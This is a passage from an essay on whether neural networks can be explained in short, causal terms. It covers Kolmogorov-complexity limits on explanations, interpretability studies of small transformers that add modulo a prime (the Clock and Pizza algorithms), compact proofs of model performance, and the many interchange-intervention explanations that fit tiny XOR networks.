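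Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that a compressed explanation leaves out edge cases, where the risks often are. This is a good objection, but it applies to representation engineering too. A single measure of honesty summarises the activity of many neurons and could easily miss the rare situation in which a model lies.

### What emergence in a language model would require

Krakauer and colleagues describe the evidence that would show a language model has higher-level variables. AI researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in scores is not enough to show that a model has such variables. Some jumps become gradual under a different measure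 of success, and even a real one need not reflect any reorganisation inside the network, since an ordinary program also starts working suddenly when someone writes its last line.

They distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, which occurs in physics and chemistry, many simple and similar parts produce complicated behaviour. "Knowledge-in" emergence occurs in organisms, economies and language models, which take in a great deal of structure from their surroundings. Test scores alone may not show whether a language model adds correctly because it has discovered a general procedure or because training has in effect programmed the answers into it piece by piece.

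At a minimum, they require coarse variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour while screening off the individual weights and activations. Screening off means that once someone knows the coarse variables, the details add nothing to the prediction. They list five signs of emergence, and expect at least some of them to be present:

- a new internal organisation that appears with scale and has a simpler description;
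- a rapid change like a phase transition, again with a new organisation;
- compressed internal representations that the system itself uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- the ability to use what it learned on one task to do a different one.

One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious because a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and because they think there is only weak evidence that it causes the network's predictions.

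They are probably too cautious about causation. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained OthelloGPT, edited the board state represented in the network's internal activity and found that its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The "bag of heuristics" is a more serious problem. If many separate rules of thumb each track a square in certain positions, the network would have no single variable for that square's state, and altering the representation in different ways might have different effects.

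A network could have useful macro-variables even if they don't screen off every detail. Temperature screens off the details of individual molecules when we are predicting the pressure on a container's walls, but not when we are predicting where one molecule will be in a second. Researchers looking for macro-variables in a language model likewise need to specify which behaviour they want to explain.

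### The four questions

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? The gas law matches air at ordinary temperatures and pressures to well within 1 per cent. In the first invented population, total cholesterol gives correct average risks for people whom nobody has treated. Ecologists can predict the mix of species in a forest only roughly.
2. Does it predict interventions? The gas law does, whatever the source of heat. Total cholesterol does so only if someone also specifies which kind will change. Ecologists can test a particular explanation in fenced plots, but they cannot rerun the forest.
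3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? For cholesterol, "a medium total protects the heart" and "a medium total damages it" could each have a flawless trial in its favour. Several stories about one invasion may also fit everything that ecologists observed.
4. How much behaviour does it leave out? The gas law leaves out nearly everything about some 10²² molecules per litre, none of which affects the pressure of a settled gas. Total cholesterol leaves out only the split between two components, but the risk of heart disease depends on it.

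## A random function that no short explanation fits

The gas law can be short because almost every arrangement of the molecules gives the same pressure. Some systems have no regularity that a short explanation could capture. The simplest example is a table filled in by tossing coins, and mathematicians can prove how poorly every short explanation fits such a table.

Suppose a score takes 20 yes-or-no answers and returns "approve" or "refuse", which makes it a function from 20 bits to one bit. A complete table of the score has one entry for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each entry.

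The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A score that approves everyone has a very low complexity. No score considered here can have a complexity much above 1,048,576 bits, because a program can always contain the whole table. Switching to another programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

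### Counting the short explanations

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defines an explanation of a system f as a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand, and measures simplicity by K(g). His explanations are therefore surrogates. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 programs of at most 1,000 bits, and 2^1,048,576 ways to fill in the table, so at most one table in 2^1,047,575 has an exact explanation that short.

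A short explanation might still be nearly right. Rao's method of proof shows that this almost never happens either:

1. Pick one explanation before anyone tosses the coins. Each coin has an even chance of agreeing with it, so on average it will be wrong about 50 per cent of the entries.
2. To be wrong about fewer than 48 per cent, it must agree with about 21,000 more coins than expected. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on such luck, puts the chance of this below e^(−2 × 0.02² × 1,048,576), which is about 2⁻¹²¹⁰.
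3. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ explanations to try. The chance that even one of them succeeds is therefore below 2¹⁰⁰¹ × 2⁻¹²¹⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁹, or about one in 10⁶³.

A thousand-bit explanation can be slightly more accurate than guessing. Someone could divide the table into about a thousand blocks and record the more common answer in each. That explanation would get roughly 49 per cent of the entries wrong.

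### Rao's theorems

By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. This follows from the definition of K, because if g matched f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The theorem makes Rudin's point about perfect surrogates precise, but it doesn't show how often a short explanation will be wrong.

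Rao's substantive result is a proof that, for almost every function from n bits to one bit, any explanation up to about 18 per cent of the length of the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For the 20-question score, that limit is about 189,000 bits, which is far more than anyone could take in. Rao states the result for all explanations except those nearly as long as the table, but that range is too wide. An explanation that stores 60 per cent of the table and guesses the rest will be wrong on only about 20 per cent of inputs.

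Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The gap theorem doesn't support this, because an explanation of the 20-question score with one wrong entry in a million would satisfy the theorem, and most people would call that error negligible.

A more encouraging result of his suggests that an explanation of a model's behaviour near one input can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model. It applies to models whose outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. To explain the whole model to within an error of δ, Rao divides the input space into small cells and records one value for each. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, a model with two input variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, needs 64 cells, while a model with ten needs about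 1.1 trillion. The explanation's length grows roughly as (L/δ)^d, where d is the number of input variables. For an explanation that covers only the inputs within a distance r of a single input, Rao puts the length at about log(Lr/δ).

The trillion cells are enough for any such model, but many need far less. For example, the average of ten inputs also changes smoothly, and its program fits on one line. In the local result, a single number is enough if r is no more than δ/L, because the output hardly changes over such a short distance. The result has a gap for larger regions, where Rao assumes that a short program can supply a different value for each part. If those values follow no pattern, the program has to store them all.

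So the proof covers only explanations such as "applicants almost identical to you score about 0.4". That is true and short, but a refused applicant can't learn from it what she would have to change. Rao takes the result to justify local methods such as LIME, but it gives them little support because they try to answer that question.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well the AI performs. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

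- the AI works in a complex environment, where the right answers are hard to compress;
- it performs well;
- people can understand the explanation, which requires at least that it be short;
- the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that someone could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as they liked.

In symbols,

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e_X| + 2 log(L|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c.

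E is the average over inputs X and right answers Y. Q(Y | X) is the probability that the AI gives the right answer, so −log Q is large when the AI does badly. e_X is the explanation of the AI's behaviour on input X, |e_X| is its length in characters, and L is now the largest number of bits per character. C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that turns X into Y, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI. In words, the AI's average error plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the right answers, apart from small corrections.

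The proof builds a program that outputs the right answer. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer calculate the probability the AI assigns to each answer. A standard code then gives more probable answers shorter labels, and the right answer's label has about −log Q bits. The explanation and the label together are enough to reproduce the right answer, so their combined length can't be less than C(Y | X).

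Two invented tasks show when the inequality matters. Suppose an AI must answer a question with a specific password of 10,000 random bits. If it always succeeds, a complete explanation of its behaviour must contain the password, so it needs about 10,000 bits. Now suppose the task is to imitate 10,000 coin tosses, and every sequence is equally likely to be the right one. The best possible AI gives every sequence the same chance, and one line explains it completely, although the right answers are just as complex as before. Suzuki and Wang recognise that their inequality implies nothing about the length of explanations if the answers are complex only because they are unpredictable.

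It also implies nothing about single yes-or-no decisions, because a program can always print the one-bit answer. It requires a long explanation when we treat many questions as one input. If the input is the list of all 1,048,576 sets of answers and the output is the whole column of coin tosses, a complete explanation of a system that is always right must be about a million bits long.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people who want good performance and readable explanations should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. They treat a surrogate as a way to give up performance instead, because a simple model can have a short, complete explanation but will do the job less well. They want AI governance to assume that explanations are always incomplete.

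That advice assumes that no short program could do what a large language model does. They call this a hypothesis and say no calculation could confirm it. The inequality also applies only to completely faithful explanations, so it doesn't rule out a short explanation that gets every probability right to within one in a million.

### The argument from size

Hendrycks and Hiscott give an informal version of the argument in AI Frontiers. They think it unlikely that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They add that if someone could, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

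Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion weights, small by the standards of 2026, takes up 28 billion bits even when each weight is rounded to four bits. Someone reading day and night at an ordinary speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take seven years. The weights are a complete explanation of the kind Erasmus and colleagues would accept, but nobody could use them as one.

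The size of a file is only an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity. We could fill in the table for the 20-question score with the first 1,048,576 cells in the middle column of rule 30, a cellular automaton whose output looks like coin tosses. The table would look as random as the original, but a very short program can generate it. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so failure to find a short program, which is Hinton's evidence, doesn't prove that there is none.

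There is direct evidence that the number of weights in a neural network is a misleading measure of its complexity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this number can greatly overstate the network's true complexity. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, point out that two networks can do equally well on their training data even if one has memorised it, using many of its weights, while the other has found a general solution that needs few. They measured how far they could compress language models of up to 6.9 billion weights before performance suffered. The results closely tracked a theoretical measure of how much information about the data the weights hold. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) adds that training creates repeated patterns in the weights, so the weights can be described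 more briefly.

Trained networks are not random functions either. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment with small networks that map seven bits to one. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so choosing each output by coin toss would produce any particular function with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Setting the networks' weights at random instead made some functions far more likely than others, and all the likely ones were simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews similar findings.

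Those networks were tiny and untrained, but the success of large ones on new cases also suggests that networks don't compute random functions. Someone who has seen half of the coin-toss table has only an even chance of guessing any other entry, so a network that does well on cases it has never seen must have learned some regularity.

Even if researchers compressed a terabyte-sized model a thousandfold, a gigabyte would remain, which is far longer than a paragraph. A language model stores a vast number of names, dates and spellings that don't follow from one another, and a complete explanation would have to include them all. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore probably right that a complete explanation of a large model can't be short. But an explanation of how a model retrieves a date doesn't need to list every date.

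A short description can also fail to explain anything. If training is exactly repeatable, the training program and its data together determine every weight. When a short program can generate the data, the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low however many weights it has. "Run this program" is then a short and perfectly faithful description, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

### Rules that nobody managed to write

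*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, by Quan Cheng, reaches a bolder conclusion from the history of expert systems. These were programs of the 1980s that ran on if-then rules, which engineers wrote after interviewing experts. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose somebody could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of rules that people could read and that described its behaviour on every input.
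3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. Step 3 is about any readable rules that anyone could write, while the evidence for step 4 comes from rules that engineers did write, mostly from what experts told them. The failure of those rules shows that experts couldn't describe everything they knew, but it leaves open whether better rules exist.

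*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studied how maths tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and written down the steps they described. Cho and colleagues instead asked the language model GPT-4o to infer the experts' steps from real tutoring conversations, the novice tutors' replies, and the replies that experts later said they would have given. Among people who had never tutored maths, those given the inferred steps came closer to the experts' scores than those given the steps that experts had described. So people can read and use some knowledge that experts failed to put into words. The inferred steps didn't close the gap completely, and they may not be the steps that experts really follow, so the result is evidence against the historical premise but doesn't prove that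 complete rules exist.

Cheng replies that expertise cannot be written down, even in principle, because its variables are continuously coupled. The best angle for a butcher's knife depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the earlier angle. But physicists write down laws for coupled variables all the time. In Newton's theory each planet's motion depends on the positions of all the others, and the law fits on one line. A language model is an even worse example of something that can't be written down, because it runs on a digital computer from a finite list of numbers. Its developers already have it in writing, but they don't have a readable version.

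Cheng also denies that another AI could supply an explanation, because someone would then have to explain that AI too. The second AI would need explaining only if people had to take its explanation on trust, but they can test it by intervening on the model it describes.

Even if the proof worked, it would show only that rules must leave out some of what a language model can do. The title makes the stronger claim that everything valuable is in the part left out. One correct explanation of an ability that expert systems lacked would refute that claim.

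### Incomplete explanations can still be causal

Suppose another 20-question score approves anyone who answers yes to the first question and rejects everyone else, unless the last four answers are all no. In that case, it looks up the result in a table filled in by coin tosses. This exception covers one in 16 sets of answers, so the table has 65,536 entries, and a perfect explanation almost certainly needs about 65,000 bits. Yet the explanation "the first answer decides" is right for about 97 per cent of all sets of answers. Outside the exception, it also correctly predicts that changing the first answer will change the result. Adding "unless the last four answers are all no" makes the explanation correct for every case it covers.

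A limit on length can't distinguish a causal explanation from one that names the wrong variable. For the invented risk score based on arrests, "flag everyone from the south" is as short as "flag anyone with three or more arrests", but only the second names a cause. Rao leaves causal explanation to future work, and Suzuki and Wang do not discuss it.

The original coin-toss score is no better evidence that complex systems allow only surrogates, because a short surrogate fits it as poorly as a short causal explanation does. If a simple model matches a system on 96 per cent of a wide range of inputs, the system has some regularity, and researchers can ask what causes it.

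### The four questions

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? For almost every coin-toss table, the best explanation of 1,000 bits is right about 52 per cent of the entries at most. The full table is right about all of them.
2. Does it predict interventions? If someone changes one of the 20 answers, a short explanation predicts little better than a coin toss whether the result will change.
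3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? Yes, until someone has seen the whole table. After a million entries, 48,576 remain, and there are 2^48,576 ways to fill them in.
4. How much behaviour does it leave out? Every entry that it doesn't store, since no entry gives any information about another. For a large language model, nobody knows how much of the behaviour is like this.

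## A small network that adds numbers on a clock face

Sums follow a rule, unlike coin tosses, so a network that has learned to add may have a short explanation. The best case for full causal explanation of trained networks comes from small networks that add numbers the way people add hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 = 37 modulo 113, because dividing 150 by 113 leaves a remainder of 37.

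In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on this task. They gave it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It quickly memorised the training pairs but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds.

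### Angles instead of numbers

The network starts by turning each number into a list of 128 values. Components called attention heads combine the lists for the two numbers, 512 artificial neurons process the result, and a final step gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. According to Nanda and colleagues, these parts carry out the following calculation:

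1. Turn each number into an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The list of values for a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give its position on a circle.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Compare the total with the angle for each possible answer c, using cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
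4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the results.

This network uses five frequencies, so the score for an answer c is roughly

Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where αₖ is the weight of frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same place.

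The arithmetic is easier to follow on a clock with seven hours. There, 5 + 4 = 2, and with two equally weighted frequencies the scores are as follows:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

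Either frequency alone would give the right answer the highest score, but by a margin of only 0.38. Using both raises the margin to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score highest are different for each frequency. Combining frequencies matters much more on the 113-hour clock, where any single frequency gives two wrong answers 99.8 per cent of the right answer's score.

### Testing the explanation by ablation

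The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. This figure measures only fidelity, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They measured the effects using the loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right answers. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
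| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the cosine and sine patterns for those frequencies in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those patterns from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

The network performed slightly better with only the components the explanation names, and worse than guessing without them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

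Jonas and Kording's lesions showed which transistors a game needed, but not what those transistors computed. Nanda and colleagues already had a candidate algorithm and used ablation to test it. They also intervened on better variables, removing whole waves rather than single neurons. The wave for frequency 14 is spread across 44 neurons, so removing neurons one at a time would probably not have revealed it.

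The explanation also accounts for grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each stage of training when restricted to the five frequencies it ended up using. This restricted performance began to improve long before the full network's accuracy on new pairs did. The network memorised for about 1,400 passes, then gradually built up the waves until about pass 9,400. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as it lost what it had memorised.

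### A different algorithm in a similar network

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention and learned to add angles, a method they call the Clock. Another, whose attention they fixed to always weight the two numbers equally, learned a method they call the Pizza.

The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but then finds the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the line on which the midpoint falls gives the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because all their midpoints are at the centre. The score for an answer c is therefore

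|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero for opposite numbers.

Both networks added perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues could distinguish them by intervening. When they kept only one circle of numbers in each network, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza network normally compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. It was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent of the time with three.

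The method a network learned depended on its width and on how much its attention could vary. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods, and many matched neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the rest arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. A causal explanation that is correct for one network can therefore be false for another that gives the same answers, so researchers have to check it for each network.

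### What the neurons do

Nanda and colleagues described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons got from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. Each neuron has its own angle φ. It responds according to how the midpoint's direction relates to φ, and then adds to the scores a wave shifted by twice φ. A single neuron gives a crude result, but the angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the neurons together approximate an integral:

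∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn, where ReLU[x] is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students draw to estimate the area under a curve. In the main network they studied, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by only 3 to 5 per cent.

Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted this Pizza network's scores better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98 per cent of the variation compared with 86 per cent. Choosing between the two explanations by fidelity alone would therefore have given the wrong answer. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which compensates for the Pizza method's usual weakness when the midpoint is close to the centre.

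McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both methods as versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for instance, the number must be 10. Since 113 is prime, a network can't split the problem in exactly this way. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer.

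McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The proof assumes that each neuron specialises in one wave, which their experiments on networks of one to four layers support. Their account covers more networks than the Clock or the Pizza alone, but it doesn't specify whether a network adds angles or finds midpoints, so it can't predict which sums will fail when only one circle is left.

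Researchers had a good account of how such networks add several years before they had one of why training produces these waves. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer what they call a "full mechanistic interpretation" of two-layer networks without attention, in which the neurons' errors cancel out as in a majority vote. They proved that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the one with the best start in the random initial weights wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because waves can represent addition, and traces them to statistics of the training data.

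### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Nanda and colleagues could check their network on every pair of numbers, but most systems have far too many inputs for that. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people understand a network better if they can prove more about its accuracy with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give each number over three times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

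There are about 17 million possible sequences of four numbers. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Knowing how the network works allows a proof to cover many sequences at once. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that if a network of this type correctly handles certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also handle related sequences correctly. Using more of the explanation of the network shortened the proof further.

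| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

All three rows describe the same networks, so the shorter proofs simply guarantee less. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

The guarantees weakened because the explanation was not fully faithful. To shorten the proofs, Gross and colleagues treated attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, which is only nearly true. A proof must hold even if whatever the explanation leaves out does the most damage possible. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the simplification fitted better. When they separately simplified each of three matrices used to compute attention, the worst-case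 errors compounded until the guarantee was worthless, although the actual errors were small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not build up.

This makes compact proofs a very demanding test. A weak guarantee may mean only that we do not know how small errors combine, not that the explanation is wrong. Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition and could prove only that the error in their integral was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, when the real error was 3 to 5 per cent. An explanation can therefore predict interventions well without supporting a strong guarantee. Ruling out rare failures does require a strong guarantee, which so far requires extra computation.

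*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares compact proofs with three other ways of explaining networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judged each by qualities that philosophers of science regard as signs of truth, such as simplicity and success on new cases. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these qualities into account.

### Do networks contain their own explanations?

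The same two researchers give a general argument for causal explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network that succeeds on new cases must have learned some regularity, so they infer that it contains structure that can be described more briefly than by listing its outputs. The steps by which the network computes an answer are then an implicit explanation that researchers can try to extract.

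An explanation can therefore be right or wrong about more than the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match what the network computes at each layer. The Clock formula fits the scores of Yip's network very well but fails this test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a pattern of activity represents something only if the pattern carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong causes a predictable error. In Nanda's network, the waves carry information about the sum, and the ablations show that the network uses it. One could test the last condition by inserting the waves for a different sum and checking whether the network outputs that sum.

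The argument gives good reason to think that networks which generalise have causal structure to find, but it does not show that people could understand that structure. A regularity may be too long for people to take in, as the theorems on length allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this and treat the claim that people can understand the structure as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms.

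They offer no arguments for the conjecture and have not yet defined the class of systems it covers. The conjecture would also be hard to refute, because a concept that nobody has translated may still be translatable. The addition networks support it only for a task that children can learn.

### Does the task need a known short solution?

Nanda and colleagues recognised standard trigonometric identities, so they may have succeeded only because people already knew a short solution. Knowing about adders would have helped Jonas and Kording in the same way.

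Background knowledge helped, because waves are hard to find without the mathematics of waves. But the researchers did not need to know the network's solution in advance. Most people would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, but Nanda's network does not work this way. Zhong and colleagues say that nobody had described the Pizza algorithm before. They found it because one of their networks behaved in ways the Clock algorithm could not explain.

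A short solution to the task does not guarantee a short explanation of the network. The networks that did not arrange numbers in circles had learned the same task, and Zhong and colleagues could not yet explain them. Nanda's network is a clearer example. After 1,400 passes, it had memorised about 3,830 sums and failed on most others. "It adds the angles" would have been a false explanation of the network at that point, even though modular addition was as simple then as it was later. A true explanation would probably have had to list many of the memorised sums.

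Whether a short causal explanation is possible therefore depends more on what the network has learned than on what people know about the task. A task with no short solution would still be an obstacle, because a network that performed it well could not have learned a short solution. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that analysing even this small network took a great deal of manual work.

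### The four questions

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? Yes. With five fitted weights, the formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in about 1.4 million scores. Using it in place of the network's own scores reduces the loss on new pairs.
2. Does it predict interventions? Yes, for removing frequencies, replacing neurons with formulas and, in the networks modulo 59, keeping a single circle.
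3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? On outputs, yes. The Clock and the Pizza both add perfectly, and the Clock formula even fits one Pizza network's scores better. Interventions on the circles tell them apart.
4. How much behaviour does it leave out? Very little of what the network does, but more of how it does it. In Nanda's network, 79 of the 512 neurons do not fit a single frequency well, and the account of neurons as thin rectangles comes from Pizza networks.

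## Small and untrained networks that fit many explanations

Interventions distinguished the Clock from the Pizza, but in some even smaller networks, many different explanations pass the same intervention tests. Researchers have also made similar tests succeed on untrained networks.

Most of these tests check whether a simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network. The algorithm has variables, such as "at least one input is 1", and a mapping pairs each value of each variable with activity in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if setting a variable always has the same effect on the output as setting the corresponding activity.

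### Swapping activity between runs

A network with two hidden units can compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Suppose the hidden unit h₁ is A + B, and h₂ is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than 0.5, and 0 if not.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
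| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst suggests that h₁ represents "A or B" (at least one input is 1), that h₂ represents "A and B", and that the network outputs 1 when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. She tests this with an interchange intervention, in which she runs the network on one input (the base) but gives one unit the value it had on another input (the source). If the base is 0, 0 and the source is 1, 1, copying h₁ from the source sets it to 2 while h₂ stays at 0, so the network outputs 1. Her algorithm also predicts 1, because "A or B" becomes true and "A and B" stays false. The match is good evidence because the network normally outputs 0 on both inputs.

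Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base and source for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after a swap. The analyst's algorithm matches the network on all 16 pairs, whether she swaps h₁ or h₂, so its IIA is 100 per cent.

In a rival explanation, h₁ is a copy of A, which the network then compares with B. This also gives the correct output for every ordinary input, so its fidelity is perfect. But if the base is 0, 0 and h₁ is swapped in from the source 0, 1, a copy of A would stay at 0 and the output would be 0, whereas the network outputs 1. The rival explanation correctly predicts the network's output for only 9 of the 16 swaps, an IIA of 56 per cent.

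In larger networks, a variable often spans many units, as the waves did in the networks that add on a clock face. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the activity back. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

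### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks on XOR and other logic gates, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections, that computed the right answers without the rest. They then looked for logic gates that each circuit's neurons could be computing. Starting from algorithms instead, they took formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 per cent. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

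- 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly;
- each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates;
- both of the algorithms they tried had perfect IIA;
- there were 159 ways to place those two algorithms in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because listing the largest circuits would have taken too long. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

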